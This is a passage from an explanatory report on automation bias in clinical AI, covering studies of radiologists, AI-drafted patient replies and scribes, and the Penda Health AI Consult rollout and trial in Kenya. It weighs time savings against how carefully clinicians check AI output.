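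Another follow-up partly confirms that experience protects people from false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

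People sometimes defer less to software than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Being assigned to review an earlier decision may have made them more critical than readers who use AI for assistance.

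Dratsch suggested several remedies in an account by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a later trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Explanations as a safeguard

Another proposed remedy, which US regulators had encouraged, is to make the AI show the basis for its answer so that clinicians can recognise faulty reasoning. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this approach with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease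 was the cause.

The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that made the AI predictions. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap laid over the chest X-ray to highlight the areas that most influenced the prediction. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmap for the age-based model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, although pneumonia is a lung disease.

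| | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore help modestly, but the clinicians remained well below their unaided accuracy, even though the heatmaps showed a fairly obvious fault. To use them, a clinician had to know what the highlighted areas meant, notice that they were irrelevant and then discount the prediction. Each step takes attention, so heatmaps are unlikely to work better on a busy shift.

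The result applies to heatmaps on X-rays, and other kinds of explanation might work differently. A text explanation that named the patient's age as the reason for diagnosing pneumonia might be easier to reject, though a well-written one could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The same research group has since tested a different safeguard, which hides predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for similar patients. Where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those who saw its predictions. Replacing the predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" partly restored accuracy.

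It also changed the kind of errors clinicians made. They more often withheld treatment that the patient needed, especially if they had never used AI in their work. They may have taken the AI's silence to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The researchers warn that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may be more dangerous than treating unnecessarily.

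The study used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. It hid every wrong one, and only about 11 percent of the hidden predictions were correct. A hospital doesn't know the diagnosis in advance, so its filter would leave some wrong predictions on the screen and probably hide more of the correct ones.

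## AI-drafted messages and notes awaiting a signature

In the heart-sound experiment, each AI answer was one word that a physician could accept or reject. A drafted reply or note contains many statements, and a clinician accepts them all with one signature. Software that drafts replies to patients' messages has spread quickly, and so have AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, a 2026 survey of 1,004 British general practitioners, found that 52 percent used generative AI in their work, up 24 percentage points in a year. About one in five used it to document consultations as they took place.

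### From draft to signature

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes how drafted replies work at UC San Diego Health. A patient writes through the online portal about a refill, a test result, paperwork or a general question, and the software usually produces a draft within a minute. The doctor sees the message and the draft together and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". By default, the software ends the reply with a statement that the named doctor reviewed and edited it, regardless of how long the doctor spent on the draft.

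An AI scribe records and transcribes the conversation, then drafts a note that the clinician edits and signs. Signing files the note in the patient's record as the clinician's own account and makes the clinician legally responsible for the text.

An error in a signed note can also affect later drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes software at Stanford that gives a language model the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. If that note leaves out a symptom, the model drafts its next reply without that information.

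### Doctors who missed planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

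In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed about two-thirds of the four erroneous drafts on average. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the child. The sample was small, so if seven of 20 doctors catch an error, the true share could be from about 18 to 57 percent. Even at 57 percent, more than four in ten doctors would miss the error.

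Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each erroneous draft without changing a word. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least 20 percent must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of checking would have been wrong about these doctors. Afterwards, 90 percent of the participants said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent thought they were safe to use.

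The simulation matched a real inbox more closely in workload than in pressure. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) cites research in which clinicians handled up to 20 messages and spent 50 minutes in the inbox each day, 37 percent of that time outside working hours. The simulation's 18 drafts are therefore close to a busy day's messages, and its participants came from 13 clinics. But neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions a time limit, and the participants had no real patients waiting for them.

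These differences could bias the catch rate in either direction. Doctors answering messages between appointments would probably check less. But the simulated patients were strangers, and a doctor who has treated someone for years may recognise a wrong drug name at once. Doctors may also take more care when a real child could be harmed.

### Time spent on drafted replies

In a five-week pilot at Stanford, 162 clinicians could use AI drafts. On average, each clinician used a draft for 20 percent of the replies that had one available. Across all replies, the rate was about 14 percent, so clinicians with many messages tended to use drafts for a smaller share of them. This may reflect different jobs more than workload, since clinical pharmacists in primary care had few messages and used drafts for 44 percent of them.

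UC San Diego turned on AI drafts for 52 volunteer physicians on two randomly assigned dates and compared these physicians with 70 colleagues who did not have the drafts. In the third study, which ran for 16 weeks, 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital chose either a draft or a blank reply for each message. For this study, the table compares replies that kept at least 10 percent of the draft with replies written from scratch.

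| | Reading before the reply | Writing the reply | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues, UC San Diego | 21.8% longer | No clear change | Not reported as an outcome |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, Netherlands | 53 seconds with a draft, 34 without | 74 seconds with a draft, 88 without | 153 seconds with a draft, 157 without |

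The Dutch clinicians started with the draft in 58 percent of replies but usually rewrote almost all of it. Only a quarter of all replies kept at least a tenth of the suggested text. When clinicians started with a draft and discarded most of it, the median reply took 171 seconds, longer than writing from scratch. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so part of the extra time may be because those messages were harder to answer.

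The extra time clinicians spent reading left little time for checking. They read for 19 seconds longer with a draft than without one. The typical Dutch draft that they kept had 53 words, which take about 13 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so they had about six seconds to compare the text with the patient's record. They may have checked more while editing, but they also finished that stage 14 seconds sooner than when they wrote the reply themselves.

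Clinicians can value drafts even when they save no time. In a Stanford pilot, the average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion also fell. Fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys and the pilot had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for the tool may account for some of the improvement. Having a draft may also make it easier to start a reply, even if the reply takes just as long overall.

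Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave physicians with more editing. The related paper *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) finds that clinicians differ considerably in what they want from a reply, and concludes that developers need to adapt the models to individual clinicians. Such adaptation could reduce routine rewriting, though a doctor might read a draft less carefully if it already sounded like her own writing.

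### Randomised trials of AI scribes

AI scribes have produced better results than drafted replies. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac at UCLA, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual for two months. Nabla users reduced documentation time by nearly 10 percent compared with usual care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Workload scores fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla on a 400-point scale, and work exhaustion also decreased.

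Rethinking Clinical Trials describes a trial at UW Health in Wisconsin that gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe at randomly assigned times over 24 weeks. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Clinicians also became less exhausted and less disengaged from other people, but their professional fulfilment did not clearly improve. A third randomised trial, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, had clinicians use two scribes in turn and also found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

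Studies with weaker designs report larger effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study without a comparison group, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, documentation took 36.3 percent of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2 percent with one. That is a 69 percent reduction, compared with about 10 percent for Nabla users at UCLA. The measures differ, but a hospital that planned its staffing around the simulated reduction would probably save less time than it expected.

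The evidence on whether AI saves time is uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimates a small average saving of 0.24 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a saving of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61, so the result is consistent with either a large saving or more time spent.

As with drafted replies, the time saved may come from less typing or from less careful reading. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* notes that the scribes in the UCLA trial made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would also need to count the errors that physicians left in.

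### Why omissions are harder to catch

In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), 64 percent of health professionals had encountered a clinically relevant error in AI-written documentation. They said they checked an average of 70 percent of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the AI more checked less completely. The true share checked may be lower, since respondents were reporting on a duty they know they have.

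In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a physician review 100 drafted replies from Stanford, and the physician found at least one error in 57 of them. Most of the errors concerned clinical reasoning. The researchers had included extra drafts that their software flagged as faulty, so the error rate in an ordinary inbox is probably lower.

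Both figures combine omissions and inventions, but a reviewer has to find the two in different ways. Suppose a patient mentions chest pain on the way out of the room and the scribe leaves it out. The doctor can check every sentence of the note, find each one true and still sign a dangerously incomplete record. To find the missing symptom, she has to recall the conversation independently and compare her memory with the note. If the scribe had instead invented a penicillin allergy, she would have a sentence in the note to question.

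Reading a fluent draft is poor preparation for this. AHRQ describes the generation effect, in which people remember information better if they produce it themselves than if they only read it. Doctors who write their own notes have to retrieve the visit from memory, and one detail may remind them of another, whereas those who read a draft start from the scribe's selection. A plausible explanation in the draft can also keep them from considering alternatives, as the stomach bug in the simulation may have done.

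Checking a draft completely against its source means reading the whole transcript. A 15-minute conversation at 150 words a minute produces 2,250 words, which take nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Few doctors could do that for 20 patients a day, so most rely on memory.

Drafts that clinicians choose to use may contain proportionally more subtle errors. Chen and colleagues used an automated checker on 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 among the rest. Clinicians seem to have rejected drafts with obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer or another patient's data. Some less visible errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failure to advise urgent care or to say which symptoms should prompt a return visit. These increases were around one percentage point or less, so they may be due to chance.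 The checker also assessed the drafts before editing, so clinicians may have corrected some of the errors.

### How saving time can reduce checking

AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tradeoff between effort and accuracy in a small experiment. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing AI drafts directly, or telling the AI what to change. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

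The numbers in this example are invented. Clinicians who write notes without AI take six minutes per note and leave a serious error in five of every 100. When an AI scribe drafts the notes, ten of every 100 drafts contain a serious error. Careful review and correction takes five minutes per note and catches the error 80 percent of the time, while a quick skim takes two minutes and catches it 30 percent of the time.

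| Invented example | Minutes per 100 notes | Serious errors left per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Write every note without AI | 600 | 5 |
| Review every draft carefully | 500 | 2 |
| Skim every draft | 200 | 7 |

If clinicians review every draft carefully, the scribe saves 100 minutes per 100 notes. If the hospital finds that it saves 220, then on these assumptions clinicians must be skimming 40 of the 100 drafts, because 60 careful reviews at five minutes each and 40 skims at two minutes each take 380 minutes, compared with 600 for writing the notes. More than half of the saving (120 minutes) comes from skimming instead of reviewing carefully, and four serious errors remain instead of two. If careful review took six minutes, as long as writing the note, the entire saving would come from skimming.

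The hospital can easily see the 220 minutes saved but not the two extra errors, and it may then fill that time with more appointments. In the before-and-after study of scribes, clinicians became more likely to agree that they could add patients to their schedule if urgently needed. If the hospital in the example permanently used all 220 minutes this way, its clinicians would have only 380 minutes to review 100 drafts. That is too little time to check them all carefully, so they would have to continue the skimming that saved the time.

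An AI scribe could save considerable time without this problem if careful review were quick. Review may be close to quick enough after short, routine consultations, because the doctor can remember everything that mattered and check the note immediately. Long visits with several complaints save the most typing but take the longest to check.

### Errors in notes written without AI

It is fairer to compare AI drafts with the notes of tired clinicians, who also forget and misremember things, than with perfect notes. Many clinicians write their notes late. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31 percent reported more than six hours of after-hours charting a week. A doctor who writes up a morning visit from memory at nine in the evening may leave out as much as an AI scribe does.

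Consultant360 reports that AI-generated notes in the Wisconsin trial led to more accurate diagnostic codes for billing, which is some indirect evidence that notes written without AI have faults. But the codes are only one part of a note, and they don't show whether the clinical history was complete.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that reviewers often rated AI replies at least as adequate and clear as clinicians' own. In one study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, health professionals judged ten replies by an older model and ten by doctors and found no significant difference in accuracy. With so few replies, the study could easily have missed a difference. Ratings of adequacy and clarity are also weak evidence about rare, dangerous omissions.

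In the invented example, AI drafts are safer than unaided notes if clinicians review them carefully, but less safe if clinicians only skim them. AI-drafted and unaided notes have the same number of serious errors when clinicians skim 60 percent of drafts. Late in a shift, clinicians may skim more, but they may also make more mistakes when they write their own notes. If unaided notes had eight serious errors per 100 by then, AI drafts would be safer even if clinicians skimmed all of them, with seven per 100. A fair test would compare signed AI notes with unaided notes from the same hour of the shift, using the recording to identify errors in both.

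Scribes might also improve checking indirectly. The randomised trials suggest that they make clinicians less exhausted, and less exhausted clinicians may pay more attention to the notes and to their patients. The benefit could disappear if the hospital fills the saved time with more work.

### Remedies for hurried review

An automated checker could search a draft for errors before the clinician sees it. Chen and colleagues tested one that compares the draft with up to five similar past messages and the replies clinicians sent. In 100 drafts reviewed by hand, a physician identified 102 specific errors. The checker found 59 of them and raised another 75 warnings that the physician did not support. A version without the past replies found 30 of the errors and raised 102 unsupported warnings.

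Even the better checker missed 42 percent of the errors, and more than half of its warnings were false. It was particularly poor at detecting drafts that broke a clinic's own rules, some of which were unwritten. Clinicians would need time to read the warnings, and a higher share would probably be false in an ordinary inbox, where errors are less common than in this sample. The study compared the checker with a physician's labels but did not test whether busy clinicians would send fewer wrong replies if they used it.

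Linking each sentence of a note to the matching part of the recording would help doctors catch made-up statements faster. If a note says that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the doctor could replay those few seconds instead of searching through the whole visit. Links can't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To help doctors catch omissions, the AI scribe would have to list what it left out, and the doctor would have to read the list.

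Marking uncertain statements could help clinicians spend their limited time on the riskiest parts of a draft. But the model could leave a confident but false statement unmarked, and clinicians may stop reading unmarked text. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when they took the absence of an AI finding as a sign that a condition was absent. Marks would also have to be rare enough for clinicians to keep responding to them.

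Delayed sending can mean requiring clinicians to open a draft before they send it, as the Dutch hospital did, or holding a finished reply for, say, ten minutes. The first rules out sending a draft unseen, but the doctors in the simulation had the drafts in front of them and still sent many unchanged. The second would let a doctor retrieve a reply if she remembered a mistake, but it would not make her look for one, and a patient with signs of a blood clot shouldn't have to wait.

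In a sampling audit, someone other than the hurried clinician checks the notes. If four in 100 signed notes contain a serious error, an audit of 50 notes will find two on average, but about one audit in eight will find none. At ten minutes per note, comparing 50 notes with their recordings takes more than eight hours. The hospital could also keep the original drafts and calculate the share of errors that clinicians corrected before signing. If 10 percent of drafts contain serious errors, a sample of 50 would include only about five such drafts, so the hospital would need to audit several hundred notes to estimate that share usefully. Audits usually happen after the clinician has signed the note, when a colleague may already have acted on it.

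## A Kenyan clinic network where the AI checks the clinician

Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, make the decisions and write the record themselves. Software called AI Consult uses a language model to check the record for their mistakes, whereas doctors who sign AI-drafted notes have to find the mistakes in the AI's draft. AI Consult runs in the background and interrupts only when it rates a problem as serious.

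Penda's 16 clinics provide primary and urgent care around the clock and record more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one visit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She then got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the alert.

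### How a review works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the current version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and each review has four steps:

1. The clinician fills in a field of the record, such as the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. When she moves on to another field, the software sends the model the record as it stands.
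2. The model also receives instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of each alert level. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as an interruptive alert.
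4. After acknowledging a red alert, she can change her decision or leave it. If she changes it, the software reviews the new entry and returns a new colour.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the review right. It first ran the review when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. In testing, some reviews also ran too early. Acknowledging a red alert about one field triggered a review of the next field while the clinician was still typing in it, which could produce another, inappropriate red alert. Engineers removed that trigger.

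Penda also relaxed the alert threshold for incomplete patient histories. The model's flags for missing detail were reasonable, but addressing them all would have required clinicians to write far longer notes than they normally do. Missing vital signs still produced a red alert.

The software returned 155,450 responses for the 20,589 visits in the study's AI group, or between seven and eight per visit. Early in the study, about 45 percent of those visits included a red alert on the first review of some part of the record. A clinician who saw 20 patients would therefore have had red alerts in about nine visits, many more interruptions than sepsis alerts would cause a ward doctor. But these alerts are easier to act on, because they concern an entry the clinician has just made and the patient is still in the room.

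### The version that clinicians had to request

In the first version, which Penda launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button and choose what kind of advice they wanted. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months, the opposite of the decline in Haifa. Penda's clinicians attributed their growing trust to repeated training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool.

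Clinicians still did not use the tool in about half of visits. Some told interviewers that they saved it for complex or ambiguous cases, so it could not correct them when they were confident but wrong. Clinicians also preferred brief advice, choosing the one-paragraph summary in 61 percent of requests. Slow internet connections sometimes delayed even these summaries.

Clinicians often asked the AI for advice and then did not act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed advice. In 62 percent of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. The physicians found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and the advice led to a full or partial correction in only 118 of them (22 percent). The AI gave potentially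 harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of those (58 percent) the final record reflected it at least partly.

Clinicians seemed to follow harmful advice more readily than helpful advice, but their tendency to leave notes unchanged may explain much of the difference. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the note. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as following harmful advice, while changing nothing after good advice would count as ignoring it.

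### Errors and visit length

Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other clinicians, the software reviewed every record but hid its output, which amounts to a silent trial. Korom and colleagues report results for 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, used the written records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

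After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per 100 visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49. The reduction is valuable for a network with 400,000 visits a year, but most errors remained.

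Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60 percent of patients gave no answer. Whether patients later seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones, probably because more of them got the medicines they expected.

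The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If this 3.4-minute difference is typical, it adds 68 minutes to a 20-patient shift. Clinicians would spend about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though the same time also helped prevent other errors. The gap was wider in visits with more reviews, which suggests clinicians used the time to respond to them. A clinic with a full waiting room would have to include this time in its review budget, or patients would wait longer.

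### Getting clinicians to respond

During the first month, clinicians had training but no organised follow-up. Penda measured their response by the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last review of at least one part of the record was red. At the start, this share was between 35 and 40 percent in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly more of the problems than those who couldn't.

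Penda's staff watched clinicians work at every clinic and found that responses arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians used the software at once, a fault that testing had missed. Engineers rewrote the code to speed it up. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

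From March, Penda added three kinds of support:

- A respected colleague at each clinic acted as a local champion, showing others how to use the tool and explaining its limits. Training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care.
- Each clinician received her own left-in-red rate and her rank among her peers, along with individual coaching. Many were surprised by how they compared.
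- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 percent in the other group. The reduction in errors also differed between the two periods.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
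| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool had a significantly greater effect once active support began, but the evidence on errors is weaker than this suggests. A rough significance test based on the published confidence intervals gives P = 0.07 for the change in treatment errors and P = 0.18 for diagnosis, and the benefit for tests became slightly smaller. The fall in the left-in-red rate is more convincing because the other group's rate hardly moved. It is still unclear how much of that fall came from coaching, faster software, or clinicians getting used to the tool.

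In the first month, when the tool was installed but not yet working properly, an infant who arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and Penda did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice. The engineering repairs, coaching and tracking of unresolved alerts were therefore part of the safety design.

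The average left-in-red rate fell, but the support did not work for every clinician. Among the tenth of clinicians who responded best, the rate fell from at most 20 percent to zero. Among the tenth who responded worst, it rose towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also encourages them to clear an alert whether or not the alert is right. A clinician can do this by improving the treatment, adding a sentence to the note or following bad advice. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. Penda could limit this risk by auditing a sample of resolved alerts as well as unresolved ones.

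### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a larger test of patient benefit, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

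Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. WEMU reports the adjusted result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

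The direction of the difference can change because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with AI and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where a larger share of patients saw clinicians with AI, the unadjusted comparison makes the AI look worse than it is.

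The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92 percent to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28 percent of cases. Some clinicians may have had good reasons they did not record, but requiring clinicians to acknowledge an alert does not seem to make them act on all of it.

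The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it comes closer than the rollout study to showing how the software performs without a special campaign. It began only four days after the rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have kept habits they had learned from AI Consult. This would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the tool's benefit.

Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, which is more encouraging for a busy clinic than the 3.4 extra minutes in the rollout. Clinicians may have become faster with practice, or the two studies may have measured time differently. More worryingly, clinicians may have spent less time on the alerts, since acknowledging an alert and ignoring it takes only seconds.

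### Better notes or better care

Both studies judged errors mainly from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the rollout, the median note had 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the non-AI group. A question that a clinician asked but did not record can look like an error, so a fuller note can improve the rating without any change in care. This problem is greatest in history-taking, which also had the largest reduction in errors.

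The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They did not know which group they were rating, so random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one. Longer notes are a more serious concern because they favour one group.

The trial's panel also rated the AI group's notes as more complete and its diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as an improvement in decisions. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever, unnecessary malaria treatment, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running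 the model cost 4 cents. The drop suggests some real change in prescribing, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

In a stronger test, a second clinician would examine the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate language-model advice at two Nigerian clinics, so the evaluation depended less on the health worker's notes.

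OpenAI's role in the rollout study is another reason for caution. The company paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment reduced the scope for bias, as did keeping the raters unaware of which group each visit came from. The Gates Foundation helped fund the later trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, though the company had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers held Penda stock options. Two panels, one of them independent of OpenAI, have now given higher ratings to notes from visits with the AI, but a benefit to patients remains unproven.

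### Waiting for the alert

Clinicians who expect the software to catch their errors may check their own work less. Before Penda added the green tick, some clinicians paused after an entry in case an alert was coming. The tick removed that delay, but it may also give false reassurance. The table shows how often the physicians in the rollout study found errors in a part of the record, grouped by the last colour the software gave that part.

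| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |

A third of treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error, and the colours gave no useful information about the choice of tests. Clinicians who take the tick as approval could make errors of omission, as in the prescribing experiment.

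So far, clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts instead of waiting for them. The share of visits with a red alert on the first review of any part of the record fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group and stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the other group. Some of the fall may come from clinicians learning what the software expects to see in a note. The AI group's results all come from periods when the tool was on, so they don't show how these clinicians would perform without it. Penda could find out by hiding the alerts from some experienced users for a few weeks. If their first entries became worse than those of clinicians who had never had the tool, that would mean they had come to depend on it.

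The software can check only what the clinician enters. In three of the 12 safety incidents reported during the rollout, it could not have helped because the record lacked the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete. The software runs in the background, so clinicians do not have to find time to open it, but a clinician in a hurry may write shorter notes, which give it less information for finding mistakes.

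## Breast screening programmes that ration radiologists' reading

At Penda, the software reviewed every visit and clinicians had to find time to respond. Breast screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have used AI partly to save clinicians' time. The AI picks out the mammograms (breast X-rays) that need less attention and the few that need more.

### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because one alone misses some cancers. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further tests, but they can discuss difficult images in a consensus meeting first.

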